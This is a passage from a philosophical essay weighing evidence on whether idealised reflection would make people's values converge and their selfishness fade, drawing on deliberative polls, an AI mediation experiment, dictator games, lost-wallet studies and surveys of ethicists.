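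In 2008 Doris and Alexandra Plakias looked for a case closer to home, using experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on the "culture of honour" in the American South, where many white men feel they must answer an insult with force. Nisbett and Cohen trace this to settlers from herding regions of Britain, where animals were easy to steal and the authorities were far away. In one experiment they wrote to hundreds of employers as a 27-year-old job applicant with a criminal record. Some letters said he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to fight, while others said he had stolen cars when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were noticeably kinder than northern ones about the killing, but no kinder about the theft. In another experiment, a researcher's accomplice bumped into male students in a corridor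 and swore at them. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose about twice as much in southerners who were insulted as in those who weren't, while the insult made little difference to northerners.

Doris and his co-authors argue that the usual explanations for moral disagreement don't work here. Northerners and southerners would agree about what happened in the bar. Southern employers weren't bending a rule in their own favour, because they were lenient towards a stranger from Michigan. They also weren't applying the same values to harsher conditions. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Moral Psychology* points out that the two regions now have similar economies. If people who share a country and a language would not converge on this, there seems little reason to expect people with less in common to do so.

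Fraser and Hauser objected in 2010 that the two groups differ only in how strongly they disapprove of violence. They preferred evidence from Chiapas in Mexico, where rural Maya do not judge a harmful act worse than an equally harmful failure to act, but urban Maya nearby do. The corridor experiment has a more basic limitation, because it measured cortisol a few minutes after an insult, and a man may not stand by that reaction the next day. The employers had time to think, but no one showed them how many people die in quarrels over honour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that such knowledge might change southern minds, but places the burden of proof on whoever claims it would. That would be reasonable if the optimist were claiming to have proved convergence, but someone who only wants to know what would happen has no reason to favour either answer.

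The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that people are much too quick to see deep differences in values. In *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental*, a post on Slate Star Codex, he says that even the hijackers of 11 September 2001 may have shared all his values. If he had believed what they did about God, the West and the likely effects of the attack, he might have wanted what they wanted.

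Foreign aid looks like a better example of a real difference, because some people say on principle that a country should look after its own citizens, and others say that foreigners matter just as much. Alexander replies that hardly anyone lives by either principle. Some of the first group give money after foreign disasters, and he has never heard the second group propose moving most of the American budget for poor people's health care to clinics in Africa. He imagines two men who each care more about their wives than about strangers and each give a little to Africa. One treats his preference for his wife as noise and concludes that everyone counts equally, while the other treats his donation as noise and concludes that those closest to us come first. Many Americans also changed their views on immigration within about ten years as the parties' positions shifted, and Alexander doubts that a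 philosophy class changed any of their minds.

This is persuasive about politics, but it supports convergence less than it seems to. The two husbands start with the same mixture of feelings and differ only over which one to treat as the mistake. Coherence alone can't settle that, so more reflection could drive them further apart. Alexander also admits some exceptions. He and a former girlfriend agreed on nearly every political and social question, but he thought there was no duty to create extra happy people and she thought there was. They argued about it perhaps a dozen times and came no closer to agreeing. A believer in divergence would expect to find this kind of disagreement between well-informed people who agree on almost everything else.

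### A weekend in Dallas

A better test would give people facts and time, and measure their views before and after. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the deliberative poll for this purpose. In September 2019 he and his colleagues brought 526 registered voters, a random sample balanced to resemble the American electorate, to Dallas for a long weekend event called America in One Room. The voters received briefing papers that experts with opposing views had checked. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. Before and after the event, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 10 ("strongly favor"). A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

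*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) focuses on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. Here are the average ratings for five of them, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take in fewer refugees | 3.3, 2.4 | 7.1, 4.7 | 3.8, 2.3 |
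| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 8.7, 9.3 | 4.6, 6.1 | 4.1, 3.1 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 8.9, 9.1 | 3.7, 4.5 | 5.2, 4.5 |
| Require zero-emission cars, trucks and buses | 6.9, 6.1 | 3.3, 3.2 | 3.7, 2.9 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1, 7.9 | 3.5, 3.0 | 4.6, 5.0 |

The largest changes were on immigration. Republican support for taking in fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, and Republican support for protecting people who arrived as children rose from 36 to 61 per cent. The control group hardly changed. On both questions Democrats moved further in the direction they already favoured, but Republicans moved more in that direction, so the gap between the parties shrank. On zero-emission vehicles, most of the change came from Democrats moving towards the Republican position.

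Accounts of the overall result differ. Stanford News (2021), describing an earlier version of the paper, reported that the parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, with statistical significance on 19. Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* says that all 26 became significantly less polarised. The second claim can't be true of the parties' averages, which moved slightly apart on the Green New Deal and on expanding oil and gas production. It fits better with the voters who began at 0 or 10, who moved closer together even on those two proposals. But these voters could not become more extreme, so some of their movement would probably have happened if the researchers had just asked them twice, and only the comparison with the control group can show how much.

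The weekend provided several ingredients of idealised reflection: information, opposing arguments and some time, though only a few hours for each issue. Most of the disagreement remained, as the last column of the table shows. The questions were also about policies, and a Republican who comes to favour protecting young immigrants may have learned who they are without changing any basic value. That supports Alexander's view that much political hostility rests on beliefs and on arguments people have never heard. It doesn't show how much the voters would agree once they had heard everything.

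It is also unclear how long the changes lasted. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) describes the moderation as short-term and includes a question for readers about why participants ultimately returned to their old views. According to Persuasion, however, the deliberators voted in the 2020 presidential election largely in line with the preferences they had expressed at the end of the weekend. Both reports could be right, because people could keep their choice of candidate while drifting back on many separate issues. If they did drift back once they were home among friends and familiar news, those surroundings may have influenced their opinions as much as the arguments did.

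### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a faster form of deliberation in which people never met. They built a system of language models called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in Britain.

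A typical group had five members, who each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then held a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements. Members ranked these, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked revised versions. Each question took about 15 minutes. The researchers also paid other participants to act as mediators and write statements. Group members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time.

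The researchers measured changes in opinion by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. The score rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Another 372 people only read and rated each other's opinions, with no mediator, and their groups' scores did not change.

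The team then recruited 200 people who resembled the British population for three weekly sessions on nine questions. Separate groups moved in the same direction on five of them, which is more interesting than agreement within a group because people in one group could not have been copying people in another. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change.

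The procedure is a weak model of reflection, though. Nobody checked facts or heard experts, and in 60.3 per cent of rounds participants said that their view had not changed. People can also agree to a statement without agreeing about the issue it describes. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a text because it reports their disagreement fairly. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up essay, explains that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsements. The system succeeded mainly by predicting which wording people would accept, and people with different aims can often accept the same wording.

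### Reasons and conformity

People whose views move closer together may have found the same reasons persuasive, or they may dislike being the odd one out. Only the first would be a sign of convergence on reflection, because a dislike of standing out could produce agreement on any view, including a mistaken one.

The organisers in Dallas took precautions against conformity. Nobody voted or tried to reach a joint decision, moderators concealed their opinions, and participants gave their final ratings in confidence. Fishkin and colleagues also cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received information without discussing it changed their minds little or not at all. This could mean that arguments only sink in during conversation, or that the presence of other people is what changes minds. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, told Stanford News that participants "began to see one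 another as human beings", and attitudes shifted as they learned how a policy would affect someone they had met. Sympathy of this kind is different from both argument and conformity. Hume would have expected it to bring people together, but it depends on whom they happen to meet.

The Habermas Machine results contain some hints of conformity. The side that began in the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved towards the majority because they had seen more statements favouring it, and they found that revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than their numbers warranted. But participants saw every statement presented as their group's view, and that label could put some pressure on them to agree. Volpe, a critic cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026),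 argues that a system built to maximise consensus may work against real deliberation, which Habermas did not think should aim at consensus.

In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave people information about others' opinions but no arguments. They took 135 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were at fault. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of Reddit users had agreed with them, some saw how certain each side had sounded, and some saw both. A control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged the dilemmas again.

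In the control group, 5.3 per cent of judgements weakened, meaning that the person changed the verdict or became less confident, compared with 15.9 per cent among people who saw how opinion was divided. Of the judgements that had room to become more confident, 8.6 per cent did so in the control group and 25.9 per cent among people who saw the division of opinion. When people saw both the division of opinion and how confident each side was, they still tended to hold firm when their own side was confident, but the other side's confidence no longer had a clear effect. Chen and colleagues note that this could help a minority resist pressure, but could equally protect a mistake from correction.

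A bare percentage can therefore change a moral judgement. This can be rational. If 90 of 100 strangers think you treated your sister badly, you have some reason to suspect that you missed something. But how much you should change your mind depends on how those strangers formed their views, which participants could not know. In the Habermas Machine experiment, reading other people's opinions left group agreement unchanged. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Chen and colleagues counted every change in an individual's confidence, in either direction, and such changes can cancel out within a group. Written opinions also come with reasons, which readers can reject.

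One further result gives more support to the hope that thinking itself brings agreement. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared three ways of preparing group members for a discussion. When an AI system had first guided members through private reflection, the gap between the group's two most extreme opinions shrank during discussion by 0.56 on the rating scale, against 0.45 and 0.37 in the other two conditions. People who had thought alone beforehand did not become more fixed in their views. The differences are small, though, and the study measured agreement after discussion, not after reflection alone.

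### Philosophers after long careers

Professional philosophers can reflect for decades rather than a weekend. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them in 2020, mostly in the English-speaking world, and 1,785 replied. Of the main theories of ethics, 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32 per cent towards deontology, which starts from duties and rights, and 31 per cent towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Some respondents chose more than one. These figures give little sign that long study leads people to the same theory.

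The philosophers agreed more about a particular case. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life while you floated in a tank, believing it was all real. About 77 per cent said they would not enter it, and 13 per cent said they would. The question was only about what they would do themselves, so we don't know whether those who refused would mind other people entering it. By Gibbard's test, some of them may have been expressing a taste and others an ideal.

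Philosophers aren't a representative sample of people who reflect, because their profession rewards them for defending distinctive positions rather than for agreeing with colleagues. They can also disagree about theory while agreeing about most of what to do. Parfit spent his last decades arguing that the best versions of Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist ethics come to the same conclusions. Still, the survey is some evidence against the view that moral disagreement comes mainly from ignorance and haste, because philosophers have less of both than almost anyone else.

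Philosophers' long training may not have brought them very close to idealised reflection. In two studies, published in 2012 and 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other people moral cases that most philosophers know well. In one case, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by turning a switch that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, you can save the five only by pushing someone in front of it. People who consider the push first tend to judge the switch more harshly, and professional philosophers showed this effect as strongly as other people did. In the earlier study, the order of the cases also influenced which general principles the philosophers later endorsed.

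The later study added a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble, with the same outcomes described either as lives saved or as deaths. The wording swayed philosophers about as much as everyone else. The effects were no smaller among those who claimed expertise on these problems or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Asking people to pause and consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects either.

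If the order of two short stories can change a specialist's opinion, that opinion is not the endpoint of her reflection, so philosophers' present disagreements are weaker evidence against convergence. But the same finding is also a small example of path dependence. With more time, people might notice the effect of order and correct for it, or they might build a whole theory on whichever judgement came first. The philosophers who endorsed different principles after reading the same cases in a different order had already begun to build on their first judgements.

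### Whether reflection makes people less selfish

The monks who feared the loss of self showed that people can hold a doctrine without it changing their choices. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked whether the same is true of ethics. In 2014 they reported a survey of 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. It covered what they thought and did about things like voting, giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. The researchers could check some answers against records or observed behaviour.

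The contrast between opinion and conduct was clearest for meat. Sixty per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other subjects. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal, about the same as the other philosophers (33 per cent) and not clearly less than the professors in other subjects (45 per cent). Ethicists also set a higher standard for charity, but their views on giving were the least closely linked to what they did. They did not behave unequivocally better than the other two groups on any of the issues.

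Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and found much the same, except that the ethicists there reported eating less meat. Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. An ethicist who concludes that everyone should eat less meat may feel no worse about eating it herself, since her colleagues eat it too. If he is right, conformity affects what people do even when argument has changed their beliefs.

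These surveys compare people who chose different careers, so they can't show how studying ethics affected anyone. Perhaps ethicists would have behaved worse without it. In a controlled trial published in 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and attended a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the control group.

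The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the control group. A second study by the same team found a similar fall, and students who saw footage of factory farms changed no more than those who only read and discussed an argument.

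So moral teaching can change what people do, at least a little and for a while. It is unclear whether the argument persuaded the students or they picked up the views of the teaching assistant and their classmates. The sacrifice was also small, because a student who gave up a burger could buy a bean burrito instead. Other experiments, in which people divide money with strangers or find lost wallets, measure selfishness more directly.

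The trial and the surveys conflict less than they seem to. The class modestly changed students who had mostly not thought about the subject, while ethicists have heard the arguments many times and settled into habits. The ethicists' results matter more for the harm claim than for the divergence claim. A professor who thinks eating meat is wrong but does it anyway has the same stated value as one who abstains. On reflection the two might rank possible worlds alike, but anyone at the mercy of either would care how that professor acts.

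### The long drift towards liberal values

Whole societies have had far longer to think than any student, and over the past few centuries many of them have abolished slavery, extended the vote and given women legal rights. The World Values Survey, which has run in dozens of countries since 1981, finds that as societies industrialise, they tend to care less about religion and traditional authority. As they grow richer and move into knowledge work, they tend to care less about economic and physical security and more about tolerance and self-expression. Michael Huemer thinks the best explanation for the spread of liberalism across cultures is that people have gradually recognised that liberal values are correct, and he treats this spread as evidence for moral realism. If he is right, we could expect the remaining disagreements to shrink as well.

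It is unclear how far values are converging. In 2024 Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed four decades of data from the World Values Survey and found that countries' values had on the whole moved further apart. The gap grew most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest, while neighbouring countries became more alike. Values can diverge in this way even if most countries are becoming more liberal, as long as the more liberal countries are changing faster. The survey is therefore stronger evidence of a trend than of different peoples coming to hold the same values.

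In Forethought's essay on convergence, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse offer three explanations of the trend that do not involve anyone discovering moral truth. One is that liberalism was a single wave that history happened to produce. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. Another is that industrial and post-industrial economies favour liberal societies, perhaps because such societies grow richer. In that case the trend could stop or reverse if economic conditions changed, for example if human labour lost its value. The third is that global trade and the risk of war give countries an incentive to conform. Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago.

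In *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (2020), Nathan Cofnas argues that large numbers of people adopt liberal values because they gain from them. A peasant doesn't need to care about strangers to prefer a society where no lord can seize his crops. If so, people who mainly want good things for themselves can converge on the same rules, though their agreement would last only as long as they needed each other's cooperation. Cofnas thinks that prosperity and lower levels of violence also make it easier to empathise with others.

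None of these explanations rules out that moral arguments also changed people's minds. Some people who read the abolitionists' arguments came to agree with them against their own interests. The fact that people profit from liberal values isn't evidence against those values either. One way to separate the explanations is to look at cases where those who suffer can't bargain, vote or protest. Forethought points out that the groups who won their rights did much of the persuading, marching and striking themselves, and that chickens can't do this. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Ignorance may explain part of that, since few people have looked inside a slaughterhouse. But ignorance is a poor explanation for why the ethicists ate meat about as often as other philosophers did, even though they condemned it more often.

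## How selfish people are in experiments, and what that is evidence of

What people eat is only a rough guide to how selfish they are, because someone ordering a burger may not be thinking about the animal. Economists measure selfishness more directly with the dictator game. One person, called the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger. The stranger has no say, and usually neither learns who the other is. A dictator who cares only about having more money will keep it all.

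Most dictators give away some of the money. In 2011 Christoph Engel published a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many earlier studies. He found that dictators gave away 28.3 per cent of the money on average and that about 36 per cent of them gave nothing, according to Flage's *Taking games* (2024).

It is less clear why they give. Someone who cares less about a stranger than about himself will share only if his last few dollars are worth less to him than his first few, or if he is following some rule about what is decent. A person can follow such a rule without caring much about the stranger.

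### When dictators can take

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested this by changing what dictators could do. He gave every student five dollars and gave the dictators another five, which they could share with a stranger in another room. In this ordinary version, 71 per cent gave something. Other dictators could also take a dollar from the stranger, and only 35 per cent of them gave anything. When dictators could take up to five dollars, 10 per cent gave, and the median dictator took $4.50.

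A fixed concern for strangers can't explain this. If Bob would rather give a dollar than give nothing, adding the option of taking a dollar shouldn't change that. List suggests that people judge what behaviour is acceptable from the options they are given. In the ordinary game, an experimenter hands the dictator some money and asks whether he would like to share it, so keeping everything is the meanest thing he can do. When he can also take the stranger's money, keeping his own and taking nothing looks fairly decent.

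In a final version, both people first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour. The dictators could still take up to five dollars, but 66 per cent neither gave nor took, 28 per cent took something and 6 per cent gave. Most of these students were unwilling to give a stranger anything, but they also chose not to take the stranger's money, because the stranger had worked for it.

Engel's meta-analysis reported that the option to take made no significant difference to giving. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed his data in 2014 and found that the option does reduce giving, though most of his other results held up. The newest replication, Abraham and Krčál's *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* (2026), also found less giving, but it was small. It tested 288 students in the Czech city of Brno, half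 of them as dictators. When dictators could only give, 64 per cent did so, compared with 42 per cent when they could also take. The difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Abraham and Krčál also ran versions in which the stranger chose whether to enter the game. They consider this more realistic because people usually ask for help before they get it. Giving then fell only from 50 to 43 per cent when taking was possible. With fewer than 40 dictators in each version, they can't rule out that this smaller drop is due to chance. The share who made the most selfish choice available changed little when taking became possible, from 36 to 32 per cent in the first pair of versions and from 50 to 43 per cent in the second. So the option to take mainly made the other dictators less generous, and doesn't seem to have turned more people into egoists.

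Dictators are more generous when the stranger starts with all the money and the dictator decides how much to take. The possible outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, but many people feel that taking is worse than failing to give. Flage pooled 39 experiments and found that strangers ended up with about 35.5 per cent of the money in these taking games, compared with 27.5 per cent in giving games.

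A dictator's giving therefore depends on both the situation and how much he cares about strangers. But the game still measures something about the person. *Gender differences in dictator giving* cites earlier studies in which people who gave more as dictators also gave more to charity and were more likely to return money to others. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report*, which pools data from 22 studies, reports that people who describe themselves as helpful tend to give more.

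### Three ways of sharing

An average doesn't show how much people differ. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 economics students to make eight or eleven choices each about dividing tokens with a stranger. The value of a token to each person varied between choices. In one choice, each token was worth one point (ten cents) to the student and two points to the stranger, and in another the values were reversed.

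The acronym in the title stands for the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a test of whether someone's choices could all come from a single ranking of outcomes. Roughly, if you choose split A when you could have had split B, you shouldn't choose B another time when you could have had A with something left over. Over 98 per cent of the students passed, ignoring a few trivial violations. Random choices usually fail this test. When Andreoni and Miller simulated students choosing at random, 78 per cent contradicted themselves over eight choices and 95 per cent over eleven.

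The students were consistent, but they followed different rules. About 23 per cent kept everything every time. Another 14 per cent always gave both people the same number of points, and 6 per cent gave each token to whoever would get more points from it, which produces the highest total. The table applies these rules to the two choices above, in which the dictator had 60 tokens to divide.

| Rule | Tokens worth double to the stranger | Tokens worth double to the dictator |
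|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Dictator 60, stranger 0 | Dictator 120, stranger 0 |
| Equalise | Dictator 40, stranger 40 | Dictator 40, stranger 40 |
| Maximise the total | Dictator 0, stranger 120 | Dictator 120, stranger 0 |

The right-hand column shows how misleading a single act can be. Someone who maximises the total keeps all the tokens when they are worth more to him and gives them all away in the other choice. An observer who saw only the choice in which he keeps them would take him for an egoist.

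The remaining 57 per cent of students didn't follow any of the three rules exactly. Andreoni and Miller matched each of them to the nearest rule, which made 47 per cent of all the students more or less selfish, 30 per cent equalisers and 22 per cent maximisers. Most students also responded to the cost of giving. In the session with the widest range of prices, they passed on 37 per cent of their tokens when a token was worth four times as much to the stranger, but only 8.5 per cent when it was worth a quarter as much.

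Some people put negative weight on the stranger, at least in some circumstances. In the same session, students faced fixed divisions of 140 tokens, such as 10 for themselves and 130 for the stranger, and chose how much each token would be worth, from nothing to ten cents. At ten cents, that division would give the student $1 and the stranger $13. A student who chose a lower value gave up some of his own money to reduce the stranger's, and 23 per cent had preferences of this kind. Unlike Gibbard's Caligula, these students may only have disliked getting so much less than the stranger.

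List's results limit what we can conclude from this consistency. Andreoni and Miller's students could give or keep money but not take it, and within those limits each student behaved as if they had settled preferences. When List also let dictators take money, many more stopped giving than would have if their preferences were settled. People seem to apply a rule consistently once they have decided what kind of situation they are in, but a small change can change their view of the situation.

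### Altruism in 76 countries

Most of these players were students, and many were American. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries that contain about 90 per cent of the world's population. To measure altruism, the survey asked people how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return. It also asked how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros, or a comparable local amount. The researchers had chosen these questions because the answers predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money.

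Falk and colleagues compared every possible pair of countries and found statistically significant differences in average altruism in 80 per cent of the pairs. But only 12.3 per cent of the variation in altruism between individuals was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Two people picked at random from one country therefore typically differ about 94 per cent as much as two people picked at random from the whole sample.

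Some of the variation within countries is probably noise, because two survey questions can't measure anyone's altruism precisely. People may also answer differently when no money is at stake. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), an online experiment with 1,195 people, found that hypothetical choices clustered around an equal split, while choices about a real pound were more spread out. A second experiment with 308 people and five pounds gave the same result. If answers to the survey's donation question cluster in a similar way, the survey may make people look more alike than they are, whereas noise would make them look more different.

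Which countries look altruistic also depends on the survey questions. In the World Values Survey, people rate how much they resemble someone who thinks it important to do something for the good of society. Falk and colleagues could compare these ratings with their own altruism scale in 35 countries, and found that the country averages were only weakly related. The ranking of countries is therefore less secure than the finding that individuals differ.

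### The lost wallets

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, measured what people do when they don't know they are being studied. Their research assistants handed 17,303 wallets to employees at banks, hotels, post offices, museums, police stations and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each time, the assistant said he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and hurried off. The wallets were transparent and held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers then waited to see which employees would write to the owner.

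Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of the wallets with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets with $94.15. There, employees reported 46 per cent of the wallets without money, 61 per cent of those with the smaller sum and 72 per cent of those with the larger sum. More than 98 per cent of the money came back in the wallets that the researchers collected, so employees weren't keeping the cash and returning the rest. Security cameras and the presence of other people made no meaningful difference to the pattern, so fear of being caught doesn't seem to explain it.

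Cohn and colleagues asked members of the public and academic economists to predict the American results, and only 18 per cent of the public and 29 per cent of the economists said that reporting would rise with the money, as it did. On average, the public expected it to fall from 73 to 55 per cent, and the economists expected a small fall, from 69 to 66 per cent. The researchers concluded from further questions that the public exaggerated the role of narrow self-interest. Pessimists who argue from everyday selfishness may be making the same mistake before they reach the question of reflection.

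The researchers left the key out of some wallets to separate two motives for returning them. A key is valuable only to its owner, so an employee who returns it is probably thinking of the owner. In the same three countries, employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also held a key. The money itself seems to affect people for a different reason. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money, while the key made no clear difference to how much it felt like stealing. Cohn and colleagues conclude that people return wallets partly out of concern for the owner and partly because they don't want to see themselves as thieves.

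Not wanting to be a thief is a self-regarding preference, but it can protect a stranger as well as sympathy does, and better when a lost wallet holds a lot of money. However, it protects the stranger only from acts that the person doing them would regard as theft, and people are good at calling what they take something other than theft.

The share of wallets reported ranged from 14 to 76 per cent across countries, though some of that range may reflect local habits. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China and also checked whether the wallets could be recovered. According to FORRT's record for *Civic honesty around the globe*, about as many employees sent an email as in the original study, but the share of wallets recovered suggested a much higher level of honesty. An employee who puts a wallet in a drawer until its owner comes back has behaved honestly, but the original study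 counted her with those who kept the money. Some employees may also have reported the wallet because they thought it was their job.

### What selfish behaviour is evidence of

Most people, then, put some weight on strangers. This doesn't depend on the dictator game alone, since employees went to some trouble over a key that was worthless to them, and most of List's students left a stranger's earnings alone. The weight varies greatly, even among students in the same economics classes, and for most people it is far below what they give themselves. The pessimist can accept all this and argue that people who put themselves first today would still do so after idealised reflection.

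People with all the facts and plenty of time to reflect might still want as much as they could get for themselves. Their self-interest might instead fade, as Parfit's did when he changed his mind about what a person is. Or they might still look after themselves first but need only a modest amount before they turned to other things.

All three possibilities predict that people will be selfish now, because nobody has been through idealised reflection and few people have everything they want. Their selfishness now is therefore very little evidence about whether they would still be selfish if they had both.

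Some invented figures show how little the evidence separates the first two possibilities. Suppose we start by thinking that self-interest is equally likely to survive or to fade. If it survives, let there be a 0.95 chance that people today would behave about as selfishly as they do. If it fades, let the chance be 0.80. The second figure is a little lower because people have already done some reflecting, and if reflection wears selfishness away we might expect to see slightly less of it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that self-interest survives:

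(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

Everything we know about ordinary selfishness has moved us from 50 per cent to 54.

The billions of selfish acts we have seen aren't separate pieces of evidence for the pessimist. If they were, ten of them would raise the probability that the pessimist is right to about 85 per cent, and a hundred would make it almost certain. But once we know that people are generally selfish before reflection, we should expect the next selfish act equally on either hypothesis, so seeing it doesn't make either one more probable.

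He would do better to dispute the 0.80. If he thinks that fading should already be obvious in people who have reflected more than most, he could lower the figure to 0.40, which would raise the probability of survival to about 70 per cent. The monks who kept the medicine and the ethicists who behaved no better than their colleagues both give him some reason to lower it. How far he should lower it depends on how close those groups came to idealised reflection, which was probably not very close. But selfishness in people who have thought hard about it is much more informative than another example from people who haven't.

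Including saturation reveals another problem. The results below assume equal starting odds on all three possibilities, and the figures are again invented.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of seeing today's selfishness | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest survives without limit | 33% | 0.95 | 35% |
| Self-interest fades | 33% | 0.80 | 30% |
| Self-interest survives but saturates | 33% | 0.95 | 35% |

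Everyday selfishness can't distinguish the first row from the third, because most people have never had enough to reach saturation. Laboratory games can't either. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 24.5 per cent when they had six dollars to divide and 23 per cent when they had ten, but nobody would expect a person's wants to run out at ten dollars. Only the behaviour of people with far more money or power than they need could provide much evidence about this.

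Optimists face a similar difficulty with the kindness people show. A player in the dictator game may give two dollars because keeping everything would look mean. With enough reflection, he might decide that his embarrassment was silly and keep the money, or he might come to give it sincerely. Generosity today is weak evidence about which would happen.

The experiments are more useful for the harm claim, which is about what people would do if others were at their mercy. A dictator who takes $4.50 from a stranger shows how he uses a little power over someone who can't resist. But the amounts are tiny and the dictator has permission to take, so this is still weak evidence of what a real ruler would do.

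### Whether people stand by their selfishness

Knowing what people think of their own selfishness would help more. Suppose two men each keep all ten dollars. One thinks this is a perfectly good way to treat a stranger, while the other wishes he were less grasping. Idealised reflection includes making one's desires fit together, so the second man's own values would push him to be less selfish. The first man's values would not, unless some new fact or argument changed his mind.

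Suppose, again with invented figures, that people would approve of their own selfishness with probability 0.8 if it were going to survive reflection and 0.3 if it were going to fade. Learning that they do approve would raise the probability that selfishness would survive reflection from 54 to about 76 per cent, a much larger change than the selfish behaviour produced. Learning that they disapprove would lower it to about 25 per cent.

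In the nearest thing to a direct test, *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people to rate their own personality traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 people who knew them well to rate the same traits and say how much they wanted the person to change. Wanting to change is common. Reynolds (2020), writing for the British Psychological Society, mentions a 2016 study in which 78 per cent of people wanted to improve on at least one of five broad personality traits.

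Sun and Goodwin found that people were less interested in changing moral traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than in changing traits less related to morality, such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness, even after accounting for how people already rated on each trait. *Why is the Self-Help Industry so Self-Focused?*, an article in the newsletter Beautiful Minds, adds that only about 9 per cent made it a priority to become more compassionate, and 3 per cent to become more moral in general.

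The pessimist can cite this as evidence. If people wished they were less selfish, they would presumably put compassion near the top of the list of traits they want to improve, and they don't. People with less desirable traits generally wanted to improve them more, but this link was weaker for moral traits. For example, unusually anxious people tend to want to be calmer, but unusually unkind people less reliably want to be kinder.

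But a person can have little desire to change because she thinks nothing is wrong, rather than because she sees that she is selfish and approves. London Business School describes later work in which Berman and Sun found that people believe they are already highly moral, and expect other changes to make them happier. The belief that they are already highly moral is the kind that idealised reflection would correct. A man who thinks he is generous and then learns how little he gives might be content or ashamed, and the survey doesn't show which.

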